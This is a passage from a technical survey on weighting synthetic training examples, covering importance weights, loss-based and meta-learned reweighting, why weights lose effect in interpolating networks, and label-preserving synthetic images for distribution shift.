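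On twelve data sets, adding TCSDG's synthetic rows to the real ones improved crop identification in 89% of paired runs and yield prediction in 74%. Balanced accuracy, the average over crops of the fraction identified correctly, rose by 0.04 on average. Rows from six other generators lowered it, and did more harm as the amount of synthetic data grew. Only the TCSDG rows had reduced weights, so the comparison is not quite even. With eight synthetic rows for each real one, a weight of 0.3 gives the synthetic rows a share s = 0.71 of the total weight, compared with 0.89 under equal weights.

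It is hard to tell how much the weights contributed. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.037 for random forests and 0.069 for support vector machines, which could use the weights, and by 0.011 for a small neural network, which could not. But the gains were larger, and ranked in the same order, when the three learners trained on synthetic rows alone, where a base weight of 0.3 cannot change the balance between real and synthetic data. TCSDG also generates extra rows for rare crops, which may raise balanced accuracy whatever the weights are.

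Quality scores are least reliable for examples designed to differ from the real data. The teacher is trained only on the real rows, so a low score can mean either that the label is wrong or that the input is unlike those rows. All the tests of TCSDG used held-out rows from the same data sets, so they measured in-distribution performance.

*Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) applies a similar rule to generated text. It rescales the scores of the selected texts so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then squares them to get the weights. A text with a rescaled score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and the lowest-scoring text gets a weight of 0.

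### Estimated importance weights

An importance weight has a more definite meaning than a quality score, but someone has to estimate it. For an input x with label y, it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) / Q(x, y) = [P(x) / Q(x)] · [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]

Here P is the real distribution and Q the generated one. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, assume that careful prompting makes the generated inputs resemble real ones. The first factor is then about 1, which leaves

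w = P(y | x) / Q(y | x)

Suppose human annotators would call a certain kind of ambiguous sentence positive 30% of the time, but a generator labels it positive 60% of the time. The positive copies get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the negative copies get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The weighted labels are then 30% positive, which matches the annotators' rate.

IMP-Loss uses two classifiers, a quality checker trained on 200 to 400 real examples and a diversity checker trained on the generated ones. Each estimates the probability of a generated example's label, and the example's weight is the quality checker's estimate divided by the diversity checker's. A generated headline whose label has a probability of 0.9 under the quality checker and 0.6 under the diversity checker gets a weight of 1.5. If the diversity checker's estimate is 0.99, because the generator has written many similar headlines, the weight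 falls to 0.91. A headline with a doubtful label, with estimates of 0.1 and 0.4, gets a weight of 0.25.

DIMP-Loss, a version that needs less compute, replaces the diversity checker with the model being trained, so the weights change at every step. The weights are derived from how much training on each generated example at the next step would raise the model's probability for the real labels. Bayes' rule turns this into a ratio. The quality checker approximates the numerator, which is the probability of the example's label under a model that has also learned from the real data. The denominator is the label's probability under the current model, so the weight falls as the model learns the example.

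Kuo and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 write training texts for three tasks, then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on those texts alone. The weights therefore only shifted influence from some generated texts to others. The table shows accuracy on real test sets, in per cent.

| Training data and weights | Financial sentiment | Irony in tweets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
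| 200 to 408 real examples, equal weights | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Generated, equal weights | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Generated, SunGen (weights learned on real examples) | 80.5 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Generated, IMP-Loss | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| Generated, DIMP-Loss | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Full real training set, equal weights | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

Models trained on thousands of equally weighted generated texts did slightly worse on two of the three tasks than models trained on a few hundred real ones. With either kind of importance weight, they did better on all three. The quality checker doesn't have to be very accurate, since its weights helped on irony even though it was right only 62.5% of the time. However, the figures are each method's best of four runs, and the same few hundred real examples were used both to train the checker and to select the final model, so differences of a point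 or so are weak evidence that one method is better.

On the financial task, with 10,012 generated and 242 real examples, training took 333 seconds with equal weights, 372 with DIMP-Loss, 733 with IMP-Loss and 2,680 with SunGen.

Both the quality term and the diversity term of the ratio matter. When Kuo and colleagues swapped some labels at random, the mislabelled texts scored high on diversity because nothing else in the data resembled them, and only the quality term kept their weights low. The diversity term also has to match the model being trained. When a larger version of BERT trained with weights from a smaller diversity checker, its accuracy on irony was 74.2%, compared with 78.8% with equal weights.

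The main weakness for OOD data is the assumption that P(x)/Q(x) is about 1, which is false when a developer deliberately asks for unusual inputs. The weights can still correct the mix of labels, but they no longer turn the generated distribution into the real one. The quality checker must also score inputs unlike any of the few hundred it was trained on.

### Weights that follow the loss

DIMP-Loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model, subject to a check on the label. Other methods use the loss without this check and need no real validation data or second model to compute the weights.

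Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, derived such a rule, MMEL, from a worst-case objective. Take one training example and K versions of it, including the original, with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K. An imaginary adversary chooses weights p₁ to p_K, which add up to one, to make this quantity as large as possible:

(p₁ℓ₁ + … + p_Kℓ_K) − λ · KL(p, uniform)

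KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the weights are from equal ones, and λ is the price of moving away from them. At the adversary's best choice, ℓ_k − λ log p_k is the same for every version, since otherwise shifting a little weight from one version to another would increase the total. Solving for the weights gives

p_k = exp(ℓ_k/λ) / (exp(ℓ₁/λ) + … + exp(ℓ_K/λ))

This formula is the softmax of the losses divided by λ. The model then takes a training step on the weighted loss, and the next step recomputes the weights. For three versions with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are:

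| Loss | Equal weights | λ = 5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

If the original is the version with a loss of 0.2, the synthetic share s rises from 0.67 with equal weights to 0.71 at λ = 5 and 0.88 at λ = 1. A loss-based rule can therefore raise s without anyone choosing to.

Yi and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using ten cropped or flipped versions of each image and λ = 1. Compared with equal weights on the same ten versions, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. Using ten versions increased the largest network's training time from 1.1 to 7.0 hours, but the weights added no measurable time. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average test score was 80.5 with the weights, 79.7 with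 equal weights and 79.6 without any generated text. These are all ordinary test sets, so the results show a modest gain in ID accuracy but not whether the weights improve robustness.

#### When the hard example is a wrong one

A high loss may mean that an example is hard or that its label is wrong. If the third version in the table is mislabelled, it still gets 72% of the weight at λ = 1. This problem can grow as the model improves. If the losses on the two correctly labelled versions fall to 0.05 and the loss on the mislabelled one rises to 4, the mislabelled version's share rises to 96%.

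Changing a word in a sentence can change its label, whereas cropping a photograph rarely does. Yi and colleagues generated sentences by hiding some of the words in a real one and letting BERT fill the gaps. When the first word of "She is my daughter" was hidden, BERT's five most likely choices were "This", "She", "That", "It" and "He". If the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, "He is my daughter" should no longer be labeled "acceptable".

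Yi and colleagues therefore had a teacher model, already trained on the task, label the generated sentences. The average score on the GLUE development sets was 84.5 with the teacher's labels and 78.1 with the original labels, compared with 83.5 for BERT trained without generated sentences. On the acceptability task, the score fell from 62.8 to 48.8. Part of this damage comes from training on wrong labels. Yi and colleagues did not report results for equal weights with the original labels, so their comparison cannot show how much the loss-based weights added to the damage.

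Later methods limit the weight of any single example. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) apply the same kind of worst-case objective to whole training sets, with the same amount of computation per step as ordinary training. They note that such objectives magnify outliers, so they clip the weights. In the table, for example, capping the loss in the formula at 1 would reduce the third version's weight from 0.72 to 0.49. Their method improved accuracy by 0.7 points on DomainBed, a set of tests in which the training and test images differ in kind, such as photographs and cartoons.

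*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reverses the rule and lowers the weight of high-loss examples, on the grounds that they are more likely to be mislabelled. Changing the sign of the loss in the softmax formula, with λ = 1, gives the three versions weights of 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also lowers the weight of a correctly labelled picture of a dog in thick fog, which may be the kind of example the developer generated the data to provide.

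Recent evidence is mixed on whether upweighting high-loss examples still helps when some labels are wrong. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), it worked better than upweighting random examples on test sets that were OOD relative to CIFAR-10, even with 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels changed at random. The paper suggests this is because mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from rare groups have consistently high ones. But *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that high loss can be an unreliable sign of a useful example when labels are noisy, and that performance drops further when the errors are concentrated in small groups.

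The second result seems more relevant to synthetic data. A generator that draws a husky when asked for a wolf will probably do so repeatedly, so its errors are systematic, and they fall mostly on the rare cases that the developer wanted more of.

Loss-based weights are still used. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for training language models, cites work in which giving larger weights to higher-loss text sped up training and improved results. Margin-based weights for adversarial examples and regret-based selection of situations in reinforcement learning also emphasise whatever is currently hard for the model.

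### Weights learned from a validation set

The fourth approach increases an example's weight if a training step on it lowers the loss on a separate validation set, and decreases the weight if the step raises that loss.

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and v the gradient of the validation loss. A gradient descent step of size η on the weighted loss changes the parameters by −η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …). To a first approximation, the validation loss then changes by −η(w₁ g₁·v + w₂ g₂·v + …), so raising w_i lowers the validation loss when g_i and v point in similar directions. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, with η = 0.1, v = 2, g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −3. The slope of the validation loss is −0.2 in w₁ and +0.6 in w₂. If both weights start at 1, a step of size 1 against these slopes changes them to 1.2 and 0.4.

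*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) credits this one-step method to a 2018 paper by Ren and colleagues, who used a small validation set with clean labels to find mislabelled training examples. The calculation assumes that the validation set resembles the data the model will be used on, which is a problem if the developer has only ordinary data for validation.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, changed what the validation set measures. Their method, MAPLE, sets part of the ordinary data aside and alternates between two levels:

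1. In the inner level, a network trains from scratch on the weighted training examples until it converges.
2. In the outer level, the method evaluates that network on the validation data with an OOD criterion and changes the weights to improve the result. It resets any negative weight to zero.

One criterion for setting the weights is the average loss on the worst 20% of validation examples. A network can do well on average by using a shortcut, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it, but the examples where the shortcut fails will be among the worst 20%.

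Zhou and colleagues used two real-image datasets in which such shortcuts work most of the time. Waterbirds contains images of land and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds. CelebA contains images of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which few of the men have. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy for the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy, in per cent.

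| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| Raising the weight of examples that an earlier model got wrong | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| MAPLE | 92.9 | 91.7 | 89.0 | 88.0 |

MAPLE had no group labels for the training images. In CelebA, blond men's share of the total weight rose from less than 1% to about 20%. Accuracy on the worst groups rose by a large amount, but average accuracy fell by 4.4 and 6.6 points.

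Learning the weights requires repeated training. The CelebA weights took about 100 updates, each of which required a newly trained network. Zhou and colleagues reduce the computation by letting many weights go to zero, and by learning the weights with a small network and reusing them for a larger one.

They also argue that weights are harder to overfit than parameters because there are fewer of them. With one weight per training image, CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 weights, while the network ResNet-18 has 11.4 million parameters. This argument weakens when a generator can supply unlimited examples. Wang and colleagues' largest pool has 50 million images, so giving each image its own weight would mean learning more weights than ResNet-18 has parameters.

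Their theory has the same limit. It bounds the gap between the learned weights and the best possible ones by a multiple of

√(2 ln(2|W|/δ) / n)

where |W| is the number of possible weightings, n is the number of validation examples and 1 − δ is the confidence. If each of 45,000 training images can only be in or out, |W| is 2 to the power 45,000. With 5,000 validation images and 95% confidence, the expression is about 3.5, which guarantees nothing about an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The evidence for MAPLE is therefore its experiments.

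Newer methods for language models use the validation loss to train a small network that predicts each example's weight, rather than learning every weight separately. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) trains this network alongside the language model, using the one-step calculation above. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) trains a weighting network that can also score a larger pool of unseen text, which would suit a developer who keeps generating more text.

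### Choosing the validation data

Learned weights, like a single share set for all the synthetic examples, suit the data the developer tunes them on. If half the validation photographs are foggy, the weights tend to make the training mix about half foggy too. If none are foggy, the foggy training photographs keep some weight only if they help the model with clear ones.

Jain, Suggala and Shenoy prove in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough weighting function, learning the weights is equivalent to training directly on the validation distribution, as long as the training data cover it. A developer who learns weights therefore still chooses a target distribution by choosing the validation set.

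They then tested which ordinary images make the best validation set. They trained a classifier on all the data and ranked the images by how clearly its output favored the right class. They moved the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection into the validation set, and learned weights for the rest. On ImageNet, with a pretrained vision model, accuracy was 83.17% with easy validation images, 83.87% with random ones and 85.09% with hard ones. Training with equal weights gave 84.11%, so learned weights lowered accuracy unless the validation images were hard. Their full method, MOLERE, learns the split and the weights together and reached 84.94%.

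Label errors are also more common among hard images, and a mislabelled validation image rewards the model for repeating the error. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy report that their choice of hard images is not competitive when label noise is very high.

Another experiment used OOD images from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Some of these images were either added to the training set or used only as validation data for weighting ordinary ImageNet photographs. Other images from the same collection were used for testing.

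| Use of the ImageNet-R images | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.65 | 46.1 |
| Extra training data | 74.89 | 47.4 |
| Validation data for learned weights | 76.14 | 49.1 |

Training on the renditions raised robustness on ImageNet-R slightly but lowered ID accuracy somewhat, while using them as validation data improved both. The pattern was the same for ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. With a larger network, using ImageNet-A as validation data raised accuracy from 77.31% to 78.12% on ImageNet and from 6.2% to 7.9% on ImageNet-A. If this holds more widely, a developer with a few hundred real foggy photographs may get better results by using them as validation data to set the weights than by training on them.

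Both collections contain real images. If the validation set were synthetic, the generator's mistakes would become part of the target, and the learned weights would favour training examples that share them. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) needs no held-out set, which spares scarce real examples. It evaluates each synthetic example using gradient feedback from the real training data. This makes the real training distribution the standard, so examples that help only on shifted inputs may look useless.

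### Weighting or discarding

Discarding an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes selection as a hard version of reweighting. It also warns that badly calibrated weights can make training unstable. Kuo and colleagues object to filtering because it discards whatever was useful in the rejected examples.

Under the mean formula, which view is right depends on the size of the shift. In the earlier example, with a shift of 1.6, a wide range of shares was better than discarding the shifted data. If the shift is 10 instead, the best share is about 0.01, and it lowers the error only from 1.00 to 0.99. A share of 0.05 raises the error to 1.15. When examples are badly wrong, a slightly too large weight therefore raises the error by much more than the best weight lowers it.

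*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of using synthetic records of multi-step tasks to train language models. Learning a weight for each record consistently beat weighting all records equally. Keeping only the successful records did poorly in most settings, and so did weighting records by quality scores from a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the learned weights used feedback from validation performance and the success filter did not, so the filter may have done worse because it relied on a poorer signal, not because it discarded data.

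Discarding synthetic examples can work well with a better signal. *Let Training Guide Selection* reports that its filter raised accuracy with fewer synthetic examples in image classification and language-model training. In a commercial system for ranking advertisements, the full synthetic pool gave worse results than real data alone, but the filtered pool gave better results.

*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) first removes most examples with a rough score and then computes precise weights for the rest, because a rough score is good enough to reject bad examples but not to set exact weights. It outperformed a method that recomputed the weights each time it picked another example. Several selection methods, including this one, used 5% of the data and beat training on all of it.

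Some examples are better relabelled than downweighted or discarded. For instance, "He is my daughter" is a good training sentence if it is labelled unacceptable. In experiments by Yi and colleagues, relabelling the generated sentences changed the average score by 6.4 points, while weighting them changed it by less than one point.

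## Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

The methods so far assume that an example with more weight has more influence on the finished model. This holds when the model can't fit every example, because the weights then affect which errors it makes. But many neural networks can interpolate, meaning they fit every training example and reach zero training error. The weights then have no training errors to shift between examples, so they may hardly change the finished model.

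### The fading effect

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They multiplied one class's loss by a fixed weight, using ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early on, networks with more weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. The differences then shrank, and by the end the weight had no clear relation to the fraction of images classified as dogs. This was also true for images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes.

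The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 models trained with different weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. The comparison favors the first figure because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

The effect of the weights also faded when BERT learned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, however, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so the weights would still have had an effect in an ordinary run.

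Three common training techniques gave different results:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the effect.
- Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, did not.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, seemed to preserve some of it. A residual network (a deeper design) still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes, but not once Byrd and Lipton removed its batch normalisation. They could not explain why.

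A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect on CIFAR-10 faded and that L2 regularisation restored some of it.

### How growing margins cancel a weight

An example's margin, m, is the score for its correct class minus the score for the wrong one. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is close to exp(−m) when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

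w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 has the same effect on the loss as subtracting ln 10, or about 2.3, from the margin. A weight of 256 is equivalent to subtracting about 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger. This increases the margins, so the fixed amount subtracted by the weight becomes small in comparison.

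In a simple case, a classifier is trained on two examples on a line, a negative one at −1 with weight 1 and a positive one at +1 with weight 10. It gives each point x the score kx + c, and its boundary is where the score is zero. With equal weights, gradient descent puts the boundary at 0. With the weight of 10, the positive example's margin ends up 2.3 larger than the negative one's, which moves the boundary toward the negative example. As both margins grow, the boundary moves back toward 0.

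| Margin of the negative example | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −0.19 |
| 10 | −0.10 |
| 50 | −0.02 |

Byrd and Lipton based their hypothesis on a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues about separable data, where some linear boundary classifies every example correctly. The proof shows that gradient descent with cross-entropy tends toward the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weighting an example is like adding copies of it at the same point, which doesn't change the maximum-margin boundary.

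The drift is very slow. In the two-example case, raising the margin from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a weighted linear classifier reaches the same limit as an unweighted one. Their bound on its distance from that limit shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps. The bound is smaller when the weights emphasise the examples nearest the boundary, so a good choice of weights can speed up training without changing the limit.

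Other losses can have the same problem for a different reason. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied squared loss, where the model tries to match a target number exactly. ("ERM" means empirical risk minimisation.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly. But each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, and if those inputs are linearly independent, only one perfect fit can be reached this way from a given starting point. Changing the weights therefore changes the steps taken during training, but any run that reaches a perfect fit from that starting point ends with the same parameters.

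This proof also covers weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. Rules that set weights based on the loss, such as MMEL, can therefore fail in the same way. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference between weighted and unweighted models vanishes as the width grows.

### What weights still do in a finite run

Training runs are finite, so the limit may matter less than what happens earlier in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With equal weights, the network had learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but did not separate the two rare digits until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on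 all four by step 70.

In a simplified model, a network learns common classes √R times as fast as rare ones, where R is the ratio of the common classes' size to that of the rare ones. For R = 10, that is about three times as fast. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency makes the speeds equal, but the network reaches the same end point with or without the weights. If a training set contains only a few synthetic foggy photographs, giving them a larger weight could likewise help the network learn from them before training stops.

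De Silva and colleagues' finding that a tuned weight still helped their deep networks is consistent with this, because weights can still have an effect in any finite training run. The proofs that this effect vanishes assume that every weight stays positive, so they don't cover MAPLE, which removes some examples by giving them zero weight and can therefore change the final boundary.

L2 regularisation works by stopping the margins from growing. In the two-example case, a strong penalty would hold the boundary well away from the middle, while a weak one would let it drift back almost to the middle. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on an apparently unrelated setting. If a developer calculates that night photographs need a weight of 50, that calculation does not give the right L2 penalty. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty must be large enough to lower performance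 on the training data significantly before the final model differs much from an unweighted one.

### Losses that keep the effect

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to the exponential tail of the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, for example as 1/m once m is above 1. With this loss, giving an example a weight of 10 has the same effect on its loss as dividing its margin by 10, whereas with an exponential tail it is like subtracting a fixed amount from the margin. In the two-example case, the positive example's margin tends toward 2.15 times the negative one's (the cube root of 10), so the boundary stays near −0.37 however long training continues.

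The usual importance weight is too small because only the cube root of the weight affects the margins. In the paper's theoretical setting, if one class has τ times as many examples as the other, a weight of about τ³ on the rare class makes test error small. For a ratio of 10, the weight would be about 1,000. In the same setting, when the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin boundary has a test error of at least 12.5%.

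They tested this on images of 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, and on a small part of the CelebA face dataset, and kept training the networks after they reached 100% training accuracy. Weighted versions of the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both datasets, by as much as 9% in test accuracy, and weights larger than the usual ones helped further. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and with it the new loss kept a clear advantage only on the cats and dogs. Another loss, which adjusts the scores for each class, did about 2% better than the new loss on cats and dogs, but only after a more thorough search for its settings.

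### Data the model cannot fit

Weights should keep their effect when a model can't fit all its training data. Noisy labels alone don't guarantee that weights will matter. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in their cat and dog data, the network still fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and the weights still had little effect.

A smaller model may be unable to do so. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied last-layer retraining, in which a developer freezes a large network and retrains only its final layer on a limited set of examples. With more examples than parameters, the layer often can't separate the classes. Weights work here, but the best weight on the rare class is larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. For squared loss and two bell-shaped classes, it is

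ρ = r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

where π is the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π, and δ is the number of parameters per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, r is 4 and ρ is 7. The table gives the error rates that their formulas imply when each class centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint.

| Method | Error on rare class (%) | Error on common class (%) |
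|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Weight of 4 on the rare class | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Weight of 7 on the rare class | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Discarding common examples until the classes are equal | 9.1 | 9.1 |

In this case, using a weight matters much more than its exact value. Raising the weight from 4 to 7 barely helps the rare class and makes the common class 1.4 points worse. As δ approaches 2π, the formula gives ever larger weights, and beyond that point no weight makes the two error rates equal.

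Training that passes over the data once is the other case where weights should keep their effect. A language model that sees each document once has little chance to memorise it, and many different words can follow the same opening, so the loss stays well above zero.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 26.25 billion tokens of general text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Mathematics supplied 9.9% of the tokens that counted toward the loss. Doubling its weight after a warm-up period raised its share of the loss weight to 18%. Compared with a model trained on the same text in the same order without the doubling, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%.

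They also tested longer runs with an automatic rule that makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss. Unlike MMEL, this rule gives more weight to text with a low loss. The longest run used 240 billion tokens, including 15 billion tokens of mathematics from a pool of 17.2 billion, so it made less than one pass over that pool. The average gain over equal weights on five benchmarks was 5.9 points after 120 billion tokens and 7.8 after 240 billion. If the weights were losing their effect, the gain should have shrunk. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, but the 17-point difference on GSM8K in the longest run is hard to attribute to chance.

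### Weighting and resampling

Resampling is not a general fix for weights losing their effect, because drawing rare examples more often amounts to copying them, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary. The advantage that An and colleagues found for resampling comes from less noisy gradients, which affect the path that training takes.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same advantage in machine translation. They trained models on 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs together with at least 40 million pairs in French or Czech. Models learned faster when Romanian was sampled more often than when its loss was given more weight, though both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. But heavy oversampling also made the model overfit Romanian while it was still learning the larger language. They therefore oversampled heavily at first and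 then returned to the natural proportions. In a test with eight languages, this matched constant oversampling on the smaller languages and improved the larger ones by 1.5 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

*Beyond Data Schedule* supports using loss weights in one-pass training. Raising the weight on mathematics doesn't reduce the room for general text, as sampling more mathematics would. In both mixtures tested, doubling this weight improved scores on both GSM8K and MMLU. The mixture with equal amounts of mathematics and general text still did best on mathematical reasoning, so weights did not entirely replace the additional data. *SoftDedup* (2024) trained a language model by sampling text less often if it resembled much of the rest of the data. Raising the ratio between the highest and lowest sampling weights from 2 to 10 lowered the model's average prediction error.

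Removing examples is different from drawing them less often. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues found that discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong competitor to their own loss function in networks that interpolate. But discarding loses data, which is why it does much worse than weighting in the table above.

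### Changing a weight or adding an example

Synthetic examples can still be useful to a network that interpolates, because the maximum-margin boundary depends on where the examples are, though not on their weights. In the two-example case, adding a synthetic negative example at 0.4 with any positive weight moves the final boundary from 0 to 0.7, halfway between the new example and the positive one. Adding one at −3 changes nothing in the limit, even with a weight of 1,000, because the original negative example is closer to the boundary.

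A small weight is poor protection against bad labels in a large network. If a picture of a husky is labelled "wolf", a weight of 0.1 slows the network in fitting that label, but the network can still fit it with enough training. Discarding or relabelling the picture is therefore safer. A small weight does protect if training stops early or the model can't fit every example.

A large supply of generated examples can itself keep a network from interpolating its training data. When Wang, Pang and colleagues ran adversarial training with their largest pool of generated images, each real image came up about 250 times as often as each generated one. A network might therefore fit all the real images closely while seeing most generated ones only a few times. The weight on the generated images should then keep more of its effect, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

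## Labelled synthetic images and sentences from shifted distributions

Adding an example can move a decision boundary that reweighting does not change, so the content of the examples matters as well as their weights. The simplest synthetic examples to make are those that keep a class label, such as a photograph of a dog with fog painted over it, a digit redrawn in new colours, a street scene from a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step), or a sentence with a few words changed. Such examples can stop a model from relying on features that merely happen to accompany a label, but the model can also learn the flaws of the tool that made them.

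### Breaking a shortcut

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 photographs show a bird against its usual background, with water birds on water and land birds on land, and the other 50 show the reverse. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of them right. A developer can generate photographs of the same birds with the backgrounds swapped. If each real photograph has a weight of 1 and the synthetic ones have a total weight of 900, usual and unusual backgrounds each have a total weight of 950, and the background no longer predicts the bird. The synthetic share of the total weight is then s = 0.47.

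Raising s further creates the reverse shortcut. At s = 0.9, about 90% of the total weight falls on birds with the wrong background, so a classifier can again do well by looking at the background and predicting the class that usually appears on the other one. Random backgrounds are safer than swapped ones. At s = 0.9, about 55% of the weight would still fall on birds with their usual background, and a higher s would only bring that closer to half.

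Counterfactual editing does the same for text. If most horror films in a set of reviews got bad ratings, a classifier may learn that the word "horror" predicts a negative label. A person or a program can change "a dull horror film" to "a gripping horror film" and the label from negative to positive. Both sentences contain "horror" but have different labels, so that word can't explain the difference.

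*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports a large effect of this kind for images. A small network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from the black-and-white MNIST collection classified 98.4% of ordinary test digits correctly, but averaged 46.0% on three other collections of digits. A method called RandConv passes each training image through a random filter that changes colour and texture, and penalises the network when its predictions for different versions of an image disagree. With RandConv, accuracy rose to 98.9% on ordinary digits and 68.7% on the other collections. The gain was largest on MNIST-M, which sets MNIST digits against coloured backgrounds (from 58.1% to 87.7%), and smaller on photographed house numbers (from 33.9% to 55.0%). The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the filtered images from that of the penalty.

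### Learning the generator's flaws

A classifier can use a flaw in the generated images as a shortcut if the flaw appears in only one class. Suppose a developer has 900 real dogs and 100 real wolves, and generates 800 more wolves whose fur is slightly blurred. Every training image with blurred fur is a wolf, so the classifier may call an out-of-focus dog a wolf. Generating both animals removes this clue, but the classifier can still learn differences between generated dogs and generated wolves that don't exist between real ones.

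Synthetic images can differ from real ones in something as basic as resolution, as *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) found when comparing the tiny images in CIFAR-100 with those from an untuned diffusion model. The difference was significant, but fine-tuning the generator on the real images narrowed it.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured the mismatch between real and generated images. They trained four kinds of generator on the classifier's own training images, which excluded outside data, and compared each classifier's error rates on real test images and newly generated ones. If the two distributions were identical, these rates would be equal apart from chance. The largest difference across 36 classifiers is therefore an estimated lower bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference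 between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

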